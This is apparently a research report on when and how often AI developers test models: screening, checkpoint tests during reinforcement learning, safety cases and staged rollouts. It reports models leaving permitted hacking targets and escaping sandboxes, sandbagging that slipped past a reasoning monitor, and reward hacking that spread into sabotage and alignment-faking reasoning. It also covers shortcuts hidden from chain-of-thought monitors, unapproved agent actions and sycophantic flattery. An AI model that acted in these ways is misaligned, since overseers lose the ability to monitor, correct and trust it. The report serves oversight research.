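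A less reassuring result from the UK institute appeared in the system card two days later. In simulated hacking tasks, Astra went outside its permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so the institute could not tell how it would behave in reality and was still running follow-up experiments. OpenAI released the model after determining its capability level but before fully establishing how safely it behaved.

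The August decision brought the stricter controls forward by up to 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for proof, staff could have kept using Astra under weaker security for most of that time.

### Quick screening tests

A developer can save time by running short automated tests on every checkpoint of a model and reserving the slow tests for those that score high enough to cause concern. Suppose it screens 200 checkpoints, of which 10 have a dangerous ability. If the short tests catch 90% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flag 10% of the others, they flag 9 dangerous checkpoints and 19 others. The developer then runs the slow tests on 28 checkpoints instead of 200, but misses one dangerous checkpoint.

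The serious error is to miss a dangerous ability in a checkpoint, and quick tests make this more likely. A screen that stopped after 24 hours would have recorded Astra's browser attack as a failure, but the attack succeeded five hours later. A screen that used the raw score on the biological weapons questions would have placed Astra below the expert level. A screen with a poor prompt may miss the same ability in every checkpoint, so running it more often will not help.

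A developer that relies on a screening test to rule out a danger assumes that the model is trying, but a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect deliberate underperformance if Astra attempted it. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the results are not evidence that it underperforms of its own accord.

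Screens can also flag too many models. Astra got full marks on the original ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting. If every new model passes the screen's threshold, each one needs the slow test and the screen saves no time. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the company's tests of autonomous work were mostly too easy, so Anthropic's conclusion about automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A survey is quick, but its results are hard to compare from one model to the next.

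### Treating "cannot rule out" as a crossing

Under the rule that OpenAI applied to Astra in August, doubt leads to precautions. This reduces the risk of acting too late, at the price of more false alarms. If precautions cost C and would prevent a loss of L from a model that really has the ability, they are worthwhile when the probability p that it has the ability is high enough:

p > C / L

If precautions cost $50 million and could prevent a loss of $500 million, a developer should take them once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. Waiting until that probability exceeds 50% would be far too late.

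A false alarm still disrupts legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also obstruct some organisations trying to repair their own systems. OpenAI also expected its monitoring to interrupt some legitimate work unrelated to security. If later tests had shown that Astra was below Critical, much of this disruption would have been unnecessary, though the company could then have relaxed the controls.

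The rule also needs tests hard enough to rule out a capability level. In biology, Astra exceeded OpenAI's provisional thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, and two of those may have become too easy. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI could still rule out the Critical level because Astra fell short on all four of the harder tests for that level. Without those harder tests, the rule might have required Critical safeguards for biology as well.

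Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5 shows that whether a model is said to cross a risk threshold can depend heavily on how much doubt the company accepts. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A strict "cannot rule out" rule might have treated that as enough to cross the threshold. A company could avoid some of this ambiguity by stating in advance how likely it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before the company acts.

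### Forecasting from earlier models

A developer can make a forecast before the new model exists, which makes it faster than any test. Evaluators also use past trends when a test gives an unclear result. METR could not get a robust time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other scores OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

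This was reasonable when several kinds of evidence agreed, but a forecast is least reliable when a model departs from the trend, which is when a warning matters most. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a poor guide to Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI had found that Sol could find flaws and produce parts of an attack but could not complete one against a hardened target without human help. On a test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. In Irregular's tests of attacks on real software and hardware, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86.

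Astra also did much better than Sol at mathematics without written reasoning, which matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The UK institute put the time horizon at 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a wide range of 8 minutes to an hour, because the benchmark was too easy for Astra. Even the low end is more than double the institute's figure for Sol.

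In biology, by contrast, a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right on some tests. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 on predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble properly, and they scored 0.42 and 0.43 on predicting whether coronaviruses would enter cells. A developer that tracked only the average improvement across all its tests would have overestimated the improvement in biology and underestimated it in hacking. Even a developer that made a separate forecast for each danger could not have used Sol's results, including its single success in 22, to justify skipping the hacking tests for Astra.

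## Dangerous behaviour that appears partway through training

Even a test that finishes before release can come too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training it. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a coding model a problem and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model writes and runs programs and uses other tools. If the model starts behaving harmfully halfway through the run, it can do so in thousands of sandboxes before anyone tests the finished version.

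### Harm from unfinished models

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 began inside the company, where testing before public release offers no protection. The models that escaped a hacking test in July and broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026).

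KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that, hours before announcing the September pause, OpenAI disclosed a review of several other incidents. Over the summer, agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In late September, OpenAI was therefore still working out what some of its agents had done weeks or months earlier.

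Anthropic took even longer to notice an incident involving an unfinished model. In January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a hacking test that was mistakenly connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for similar incidents but missed this one. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. By then the public had been using the finished model for about six months. Anthropic had the record all along, so almost all of the response delay came from nobody looking at it. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

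Staff may also use unfinished models in their ordinary work. Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Published rules only partly cover this period. METR found that safety policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after release, but OpenAI's governance framework applies to externally released models, and to internal ones only in some cases.

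### Whether abilities appear suddenly

How often a developer needs to test a model during training depends on how abruptly the model can change. In 2022 and 2023, researchers debated whether abilities appear abruptly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, and then accuracy rose sharply at a certain size. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, earlier tests would give a developer no warning.

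Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the choice of metric. Many of the tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. Suppose an answer has n parts and the model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then:

p^n

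If an answer has ten parts and all must be right, a model that gets each part right 80% of the time gets 11% of whole answers right. At 90% per part it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. The score seems to leap even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. They also produced seemingly sudden abilities in image models by scoring them in the same way.

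This was a strong objection to the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, but the jumps can still be dangerous. A break-in that needs ten successful steps is also all-or-nothing, because it fails if any step fails. A developer can use the score for each step as an early warning and the score for the whole attack as a measure of the danger. The step scores would rise well before the whole-attack score did.

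Both papers mainly compared finished models of different sizes. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied individual training runs and found that, during a short window early in pretraining, language models become much better at using earlier parts of a text. The change was abrupt enough to leave a visible bump in the curve of the model's overall error. Some sudden changes within a run are therefore real, though this one involved a basic skill, not a dangerous one.

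Reinforcement learning has its own way of producing sudden change. A model occasionally tries a shortcut, the scoring system rewards it, and the shortcut becomes more likely, which gives training more examples to reward. In a simple version of this process, the odds of taking the shortcut double every h training steps:

odds after t steps = starting odds × 2^(t/h)

Suppose the model starts by taking the shortcut in 0.1% of attempts, and h is 10. It takes the shortcut in about 3% of attempts after 50 steps, 51% after 100 and 97% after 150. The growth follows the same rule throughout, but an engineer who checked only at the start and after 150 steps would see the model go from almost never taking the shortcut to almost always taking it.

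Real training runs are less regular, and researchers are only beginning to measure what drives them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the method works on the largest models, developers might be able to measure the doubling rate instead of guessing it.

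### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is taking a shortcut to get a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might make its program exit with a success code before the tests have run. This wastes training and produces bad code, but Anthropic researchers found in late 2025 that it can also have much wider effects.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat, either by training it on documents that described the cheats or by describing them in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses in training, choosing tasks on which these cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, as expected. When its rate of cheating began to climb quickly, its scores on tests for other kinds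 of misbehaviour also rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways.

When the researchers gave the model a job in AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

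A developer would have seen the problem most clearly by testing the model after the cheating began but before the safety training. Earlier tests would have found nothing wrong, and tests done after the safety training would have found little wrong if they used only conversation. Still, the researchers had supplied the cheats and picked vulnerable tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that this behaviour can appear than of how often it does.

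The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with publicly available models and got weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on competitive programming problems with three built-in opportunities to cheat. In one version, they described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but all four still learned to cheat under most settings. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, that described the cheats. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat without any hint in their instructions, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

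Cheating only sometimes led to other misbehaviour. The model with the highest overall rate in the second version, a small Olmo, misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests. In one of those tests it framed a colleague 65% of the time, which accounted for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. In a second run with a different random seed, that rate was 39%. A developer that watched only the average could miss a severe problem, and training the same model twice could produce quite different results.

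Golechha and colleagues also ran the same training with the cheats disabled, and the small Olmo's misbehaviour still increased slightly, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. In two of the four models, the misbehaviour score had already risen after training on the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this early rise in its own study. A developer that took its first measurement during reinforcement learning would treat the raised score as normal.

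Tracking a behaviour through a run can also rule out a suspected cause. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic checked whether training had taught them to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue a task. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common during training. Anthropic concluded that its training tasks did not directly encourage this behaviour, though it could not identify a single root cause.

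### When the reading improves and the behaviour does not

Developers often look for reward hacking in a model's written reasoning, which can be surprisingly explicit about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly applied to this reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which looked like a large improvement.

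The model had mostly become quieter about its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. Over the same period, features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

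The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. But in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring system, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them.

A short calculation shows how far such an indicator can mislead. Let H be the true rate of shortcuts and s the share that the model takes silently. Someone who reads the reasoning can see at most:

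H × (1 − s)

Suppose the actual number of shortcuts rose by that 26%, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The visible ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Given the silent shares Google measured, the true rate could have risen by almost 40% before the visible rate increased at all.

OpenAI researchers had found the same effect in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* showed that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone. But when the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. The blogger thezvi concluded in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train a model this way, though Google's error shows that a company can do so by accident.

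This may also happen without a penalty on the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues used a common training setting that discourages a model from moving too far from its starting point. When they made this setting stronger, one of their models more often worked towards an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheated anyway. Anthropic had a different problem with Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real systems during a hacking test while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

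A developer needs at least one indicator that does not depend on what the model writes about itself. Google's was based on features of the finished solutions. If that measure rises while the model openly discusses shortcuts less often, the developer has reason to stop trusting the model's discussion as an indicator.

### How often to test a checkpoint

The most direct way to catch a change during a run is to test checkpoints and compare the results with those from earlier checkpoints. The developer has to decide how far apart the checkpoints should be and how many attempts to run on each.

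The number of attempts determines how rare a behaviour the test can find. If a model misbehaves in a share r of attempts, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

A developer needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. With only 30 attempts, the developer doesn't have that chance until the behaviour's rate has reached about 10%.

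The interval between tests then depends on how fast the behaviour spreads. Suppose again that the odds of cheating double every ten training steps, and that the developer wants to step in before the model cheats in 20% of attempts. Going from 1% to 20% takes about 46 steps. Suppose also that the developer runs 300 attempts every 20 steps and gets the results 10 steps later. In the worst case, the behaviour reaches 1% just after a test, and the rate is about 7.5% by the time the developer knows. With a test every 100 steps, it would be 95%.

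A developer can't know a new behaviour's doubling rate in advance, but can estimate it from earlier runs or smaller models. It should leave a generous margin, because the runs in the UK institute's experiments varied so much. It could also set intervals by growth in computing power, but a behaviour can emerge during reinforcement learning with very little extra computation.

Frequent testing can take little compute when the tasks are short. A run of 1,000 steps with a test of 300 attempts every 20 steps needs 15,000 attempts. The same schedule is unrealistic for long tasks. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, each attempt involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model. At 10 hours each, 15,000 attempts would take 150,000 hours of model time. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait, but each result would still take at least 10 hours.

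During that wait, the developer can keep training and accept that the result describes an older version of the model, or pause until the result arrives. Pausing for 10 hours at each of 50 checkpoints would add almost three weeks to the run and leave expensive hardware idle. Short screening tests at most checkpoints would avoid much of that delay, and live monitoring of the training attempts can cover some of the time in between.

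Developers can use the rate of cheating during training to help choose which checkpoints get the long tests. Training already scores every attempt, so they can measure this rate throughout the run with little extra work, as Golechha and colleagues did. In Anthropic's study, wider misbehaviour increased when cheating rose sharply. A sudden rise in cheating is therefore a good reason to run the fuller tests at once, even if they are not due for days. It doesn't prove that anything else has gone wrong, since several of the UK institute's models cheated without becoming much worse in other ways.

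### What checkpoint tests miss

A behaviour can appear and disappear between two tests. One of the larger Olmo models learned to cheat during a run, did so repeatedly, and then stopped, so a test of the finished model would have found little cheating. If a developer saves more checkpoints than it plans to test, it can go back and find out when a problem began, but any damage will already have happened.

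Later training can also hide behaviour that an earlier stage produced. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that OpenAI's released model o3 scored lower than two other checkpoints on the behaviour in question. Commenters suggested that safety training had undone or masked a drive to obtain reward that earlier training had created, and that more training for capability might bring it back. This is only a suggestion, but it is consistent with MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that safety training fixed the model's behaviour in conversation but not in its work as an agent. A developer that resumes training from a well-behaved model should not assume that its earlier results still hold.

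Tests may also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and took actions that nobody had approved. The existing tests had not captured this behaviour, and staff discovered it only when the model misbehaved during limited, monitored internal use. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. When the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use, which suggests that they measured something relevant.

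Anthropic's pre-release checks had a similar gap and gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world, so testing more checkpoints with the old exercises would not have helped. It has since added such an exercise, but expects that other gaps remain.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that models are getting better at recognising tests, and describes an attempt to make this harder. The researchers gave models coding tasks in real internal research projects, where a model with bad aims could try to tamper with safeguards, and did not plant any weaknesses. Such tests resemble the work models would do for the company's own staff, so they are especially useful before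 internal deployment. A checkpoint that passes may still have recognised the test, and if models get better at this during a run, later results become harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Safety documentation for training runs

Because checkpoint tests leave so much uncovered, a developer also needs a reason to think a run is safe before it starts. Other industries set out such reasons in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deployment to development, including training and fine-tuning.

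After its July incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Small runs can reveal problems early and with less compute, but they may miss behaviour that depends on a more capable model.

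On 28 September, a few days after the second pause began, OpenAI published its early guidelines, which call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, but accepts that it will be hard to make the argument as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

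According to 卜's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the sandboxes contain the model and how staff monitor it. The developer should find and fix training tasks that reward cheating, and check whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the people running the training must answer. Senior leaders review the result, and internal auditors get enough access to check it.

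These requirements address several of the failures described above. A reviewer required to look for holes might have asked whether Google's penalty could affect the model's written reasoning, or whether Anthropic's test environment really had no connection to the internet. But a reviewer can only ask about dangers that somebody has thought of. The guidelines also apply only to OpenAI, which was still putting them into practice when it published them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later proposed common rules, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate at each new level of capability. The proposal did not specify the first level or how to pass the check.

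The September guideline covers both new training runs and those already under way. Teams should have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if they discover a problem that could invalidate their safety case, such as a new security flaw. Developers therefore have to update the safety case as the model changes during training, which requires new checkpoint results.

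## Updates to deployed chatbots that make behaviour worse

Developers keep adjusting a chatbot's tone, instructions and reasoning time after release, and any of these changes can make it behave worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after putting the new version through all its usual checks. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

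### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them in a single model. They train it on examples of ideal answers and then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some signals score whether the answer is correct or safe, and others score whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine how the chatbot behaves.

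The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The updated chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

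Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, chat performance, and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it felt to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block the launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and false statements, mainly to track its overall progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

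Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT reached the A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user.

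Accounts of this warning differ. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts but launched the model because the trial users had liked it.

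The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. They began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that free users had the old version back and that paying users would probably get it later that day.

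The episode lasted about five days, but the rollback only partly solved the problem because the version it restored, a late-March model called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT did not get a less flattering default model until GPT-5 arrived in August.

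### No test for flattery, and a warning that lost to good numbers

OpenAI's launch tests could not have caught the sycophancy because none of them measured it. The company had listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not turned that research into a test for new versions. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Faster reporting before the launch would have made no difference, because OpenAI had no risk indicator for sycophancy and therefore no results to report.

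In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked senior colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress, so they could not tell whether the emails came from a few unusual users or reflected a wider change.

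The expert testers' warning also came in time, before HH reached the public outside the trial. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over these experts. The A/B result was weak evidence against their concern. Many people will probably like a model that flatters them and come back to it, so one would expect HH to be popular whether the experts were right or wrong.

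OpenAI was later much more cautious when it could not rule out that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability. A similar rule for behaviour would have held back HH until someone had examined the testers' complaint, and delaying a personality change by a week would have done little harm.

Faster reporting could have helped only after the launch. Automatically measuring flattery in Friday's conversations might have brought the Sunday night fix forward by a day or two. That would have spared many people the flattery, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

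The similarity between HH and GG suggests another weakness in testing updates. A company naturally compares each version with the one before it, so a series of small changes can go unnoticed. Suppose each of five updates makes a chatbot flatter people 10% more often, and the company's test only detects increases of 20% or more. None of the updates fails, but the final version flatters people 61% more often than the original. To detect the total increase, the company would also have to compare each update with a fixed older version.

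### Other updates that went wrong

A chatbot can change substantially while keeping the same name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. GPT-3.5, the older model, improved from 50% to 76% on the same questions.

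AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that an early version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model would get full marks by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". The figures above come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, which answers part of the objection. But a model that gave the same answer every time would still score about 50% on the revised test, and the June version, which scored 51%, called almost every number composite. It had also stopped working through the problem, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

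The critics' broader point still holds, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving its abilities largely intact. A company that repeats only its tests of dangerous capabilities after an update may therefore miss what changed. The problem persists in newer models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

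Some updates go wrong much more abruptly. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the change accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. Grok soon began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched it off after 16 hours and later removed the old code. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok had also engaged in Holocaust denial that May, which xAI blamed on "an unauthorized modification" to its system prompt. xAI responded by publishing the prompt, but this could not prevent a fault elsewhere in the code.

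A fault can also last for weeks if it affects few conversations. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) puts the initial share at about 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to those servers, and complaints jumped. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

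Two other bugs had appeared in late August, with different symptoms on different models, so users' reports did not point to any one cause. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to that day's change.

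In spring 2026, it was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, so the tool became forgetful. It fixed this on 10 April.
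- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The forgetfulness bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it asked two of its models to review the faulty code with the necessary context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not, so better models may make code review more effective.

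OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two more cases. In June 2025, the company rolled back an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flagged as potentially unacceptable. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2's reasoning settings, Standard and Light, and accidentally shortened the Extended setting too. It restored Extended 25 days later.

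*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, staff checked its verbal habits and found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%. They did not consider this especially alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, they found the main source, a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. Answers using that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit had also spread to answers that did not use the personality.

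OpenAI removed the reward and the Nerdy personality. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5 on data that contained many mentions of the same creatures, and it had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. A rollback can remove a habit from the current chatbot but leave it in the data used to train the next one. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a more dangerous habit could spread in the same way.

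Both times in the table start from the day the change went live. Detection means the first clear sign of a problem, even if the company did not yet know the cause.

| Change | How the problem came to light | Time to detection | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | User complaints and staff monitoring | about 2 days | about 5 days, partial |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Automated monitoring | under a week | rollback began in under a week |
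| Grok, July 2025 | Public posts on X | under 16 hours | 16 hours to switch off |
| Claude routing, August 2025 | User complaints | about 24 days | 30 days |
| GPT-5.1's goblins, November 2025 | User complaints and a staff check | within the month | about 4 months |
| GPT-5.2 reasoning time, January 2026 | Not disclosed | at most 25 days | 25 days |
| Claude Code reasoning, March 2026 | User complaints | soon after the change | 34 days |
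| Claude Code forgetfulness, March 2026 | User complaints | at most 15 days | 15 days |
| Claude Code short answers, April 2026 | Broader tests after complaints | at most 4 days | 4 days |

The fastest repairs were possible before the company understood the fault. xAI could switch Grok off, and OpenAI could restore an earlier model, while the investigation continued. Anthropic took longer when it first had to work out which of several changes was responsible. A company can prepare by keeping a working earlier version and a dated record of every change, including changes to servers and instructions that do not alter the model itself.

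### What a staged rollout can detect

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. At each stage it watches for problems for a set time, called a soak period, before releasing the update to more users. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable.

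Statistics limit how much reassurance a small stage can give. Suppose n independent conversations show no harm. As with checkpoint tests, a company can find the highest harm rate p still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, by setting the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p:

p ≈ 3 / n

A company therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without harm to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. At ChatGPT's size in 2025, even very low rates would have affected many people. The next table assumes that each of its 500 million weekly users has one conversation a week.

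| Trial conversations with no harm | Highest harm rate not ruled out | Harmful conversations a week at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 500 |

ChatGPT could easily supply the conversations, since even a rollout stage covering 1% of users would have reached 5 million people a week. Judging them correctly is harder. People can't read millions of conversations, so the company would use another AI model as a judge. If the judge misses half of the harmful conversations, the company needs twice as many conversations to reach the same bound. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a trial of 30,000 produces about 300 false alarms, and someone has to check them all before concluding that the trial found no harmful conversations.

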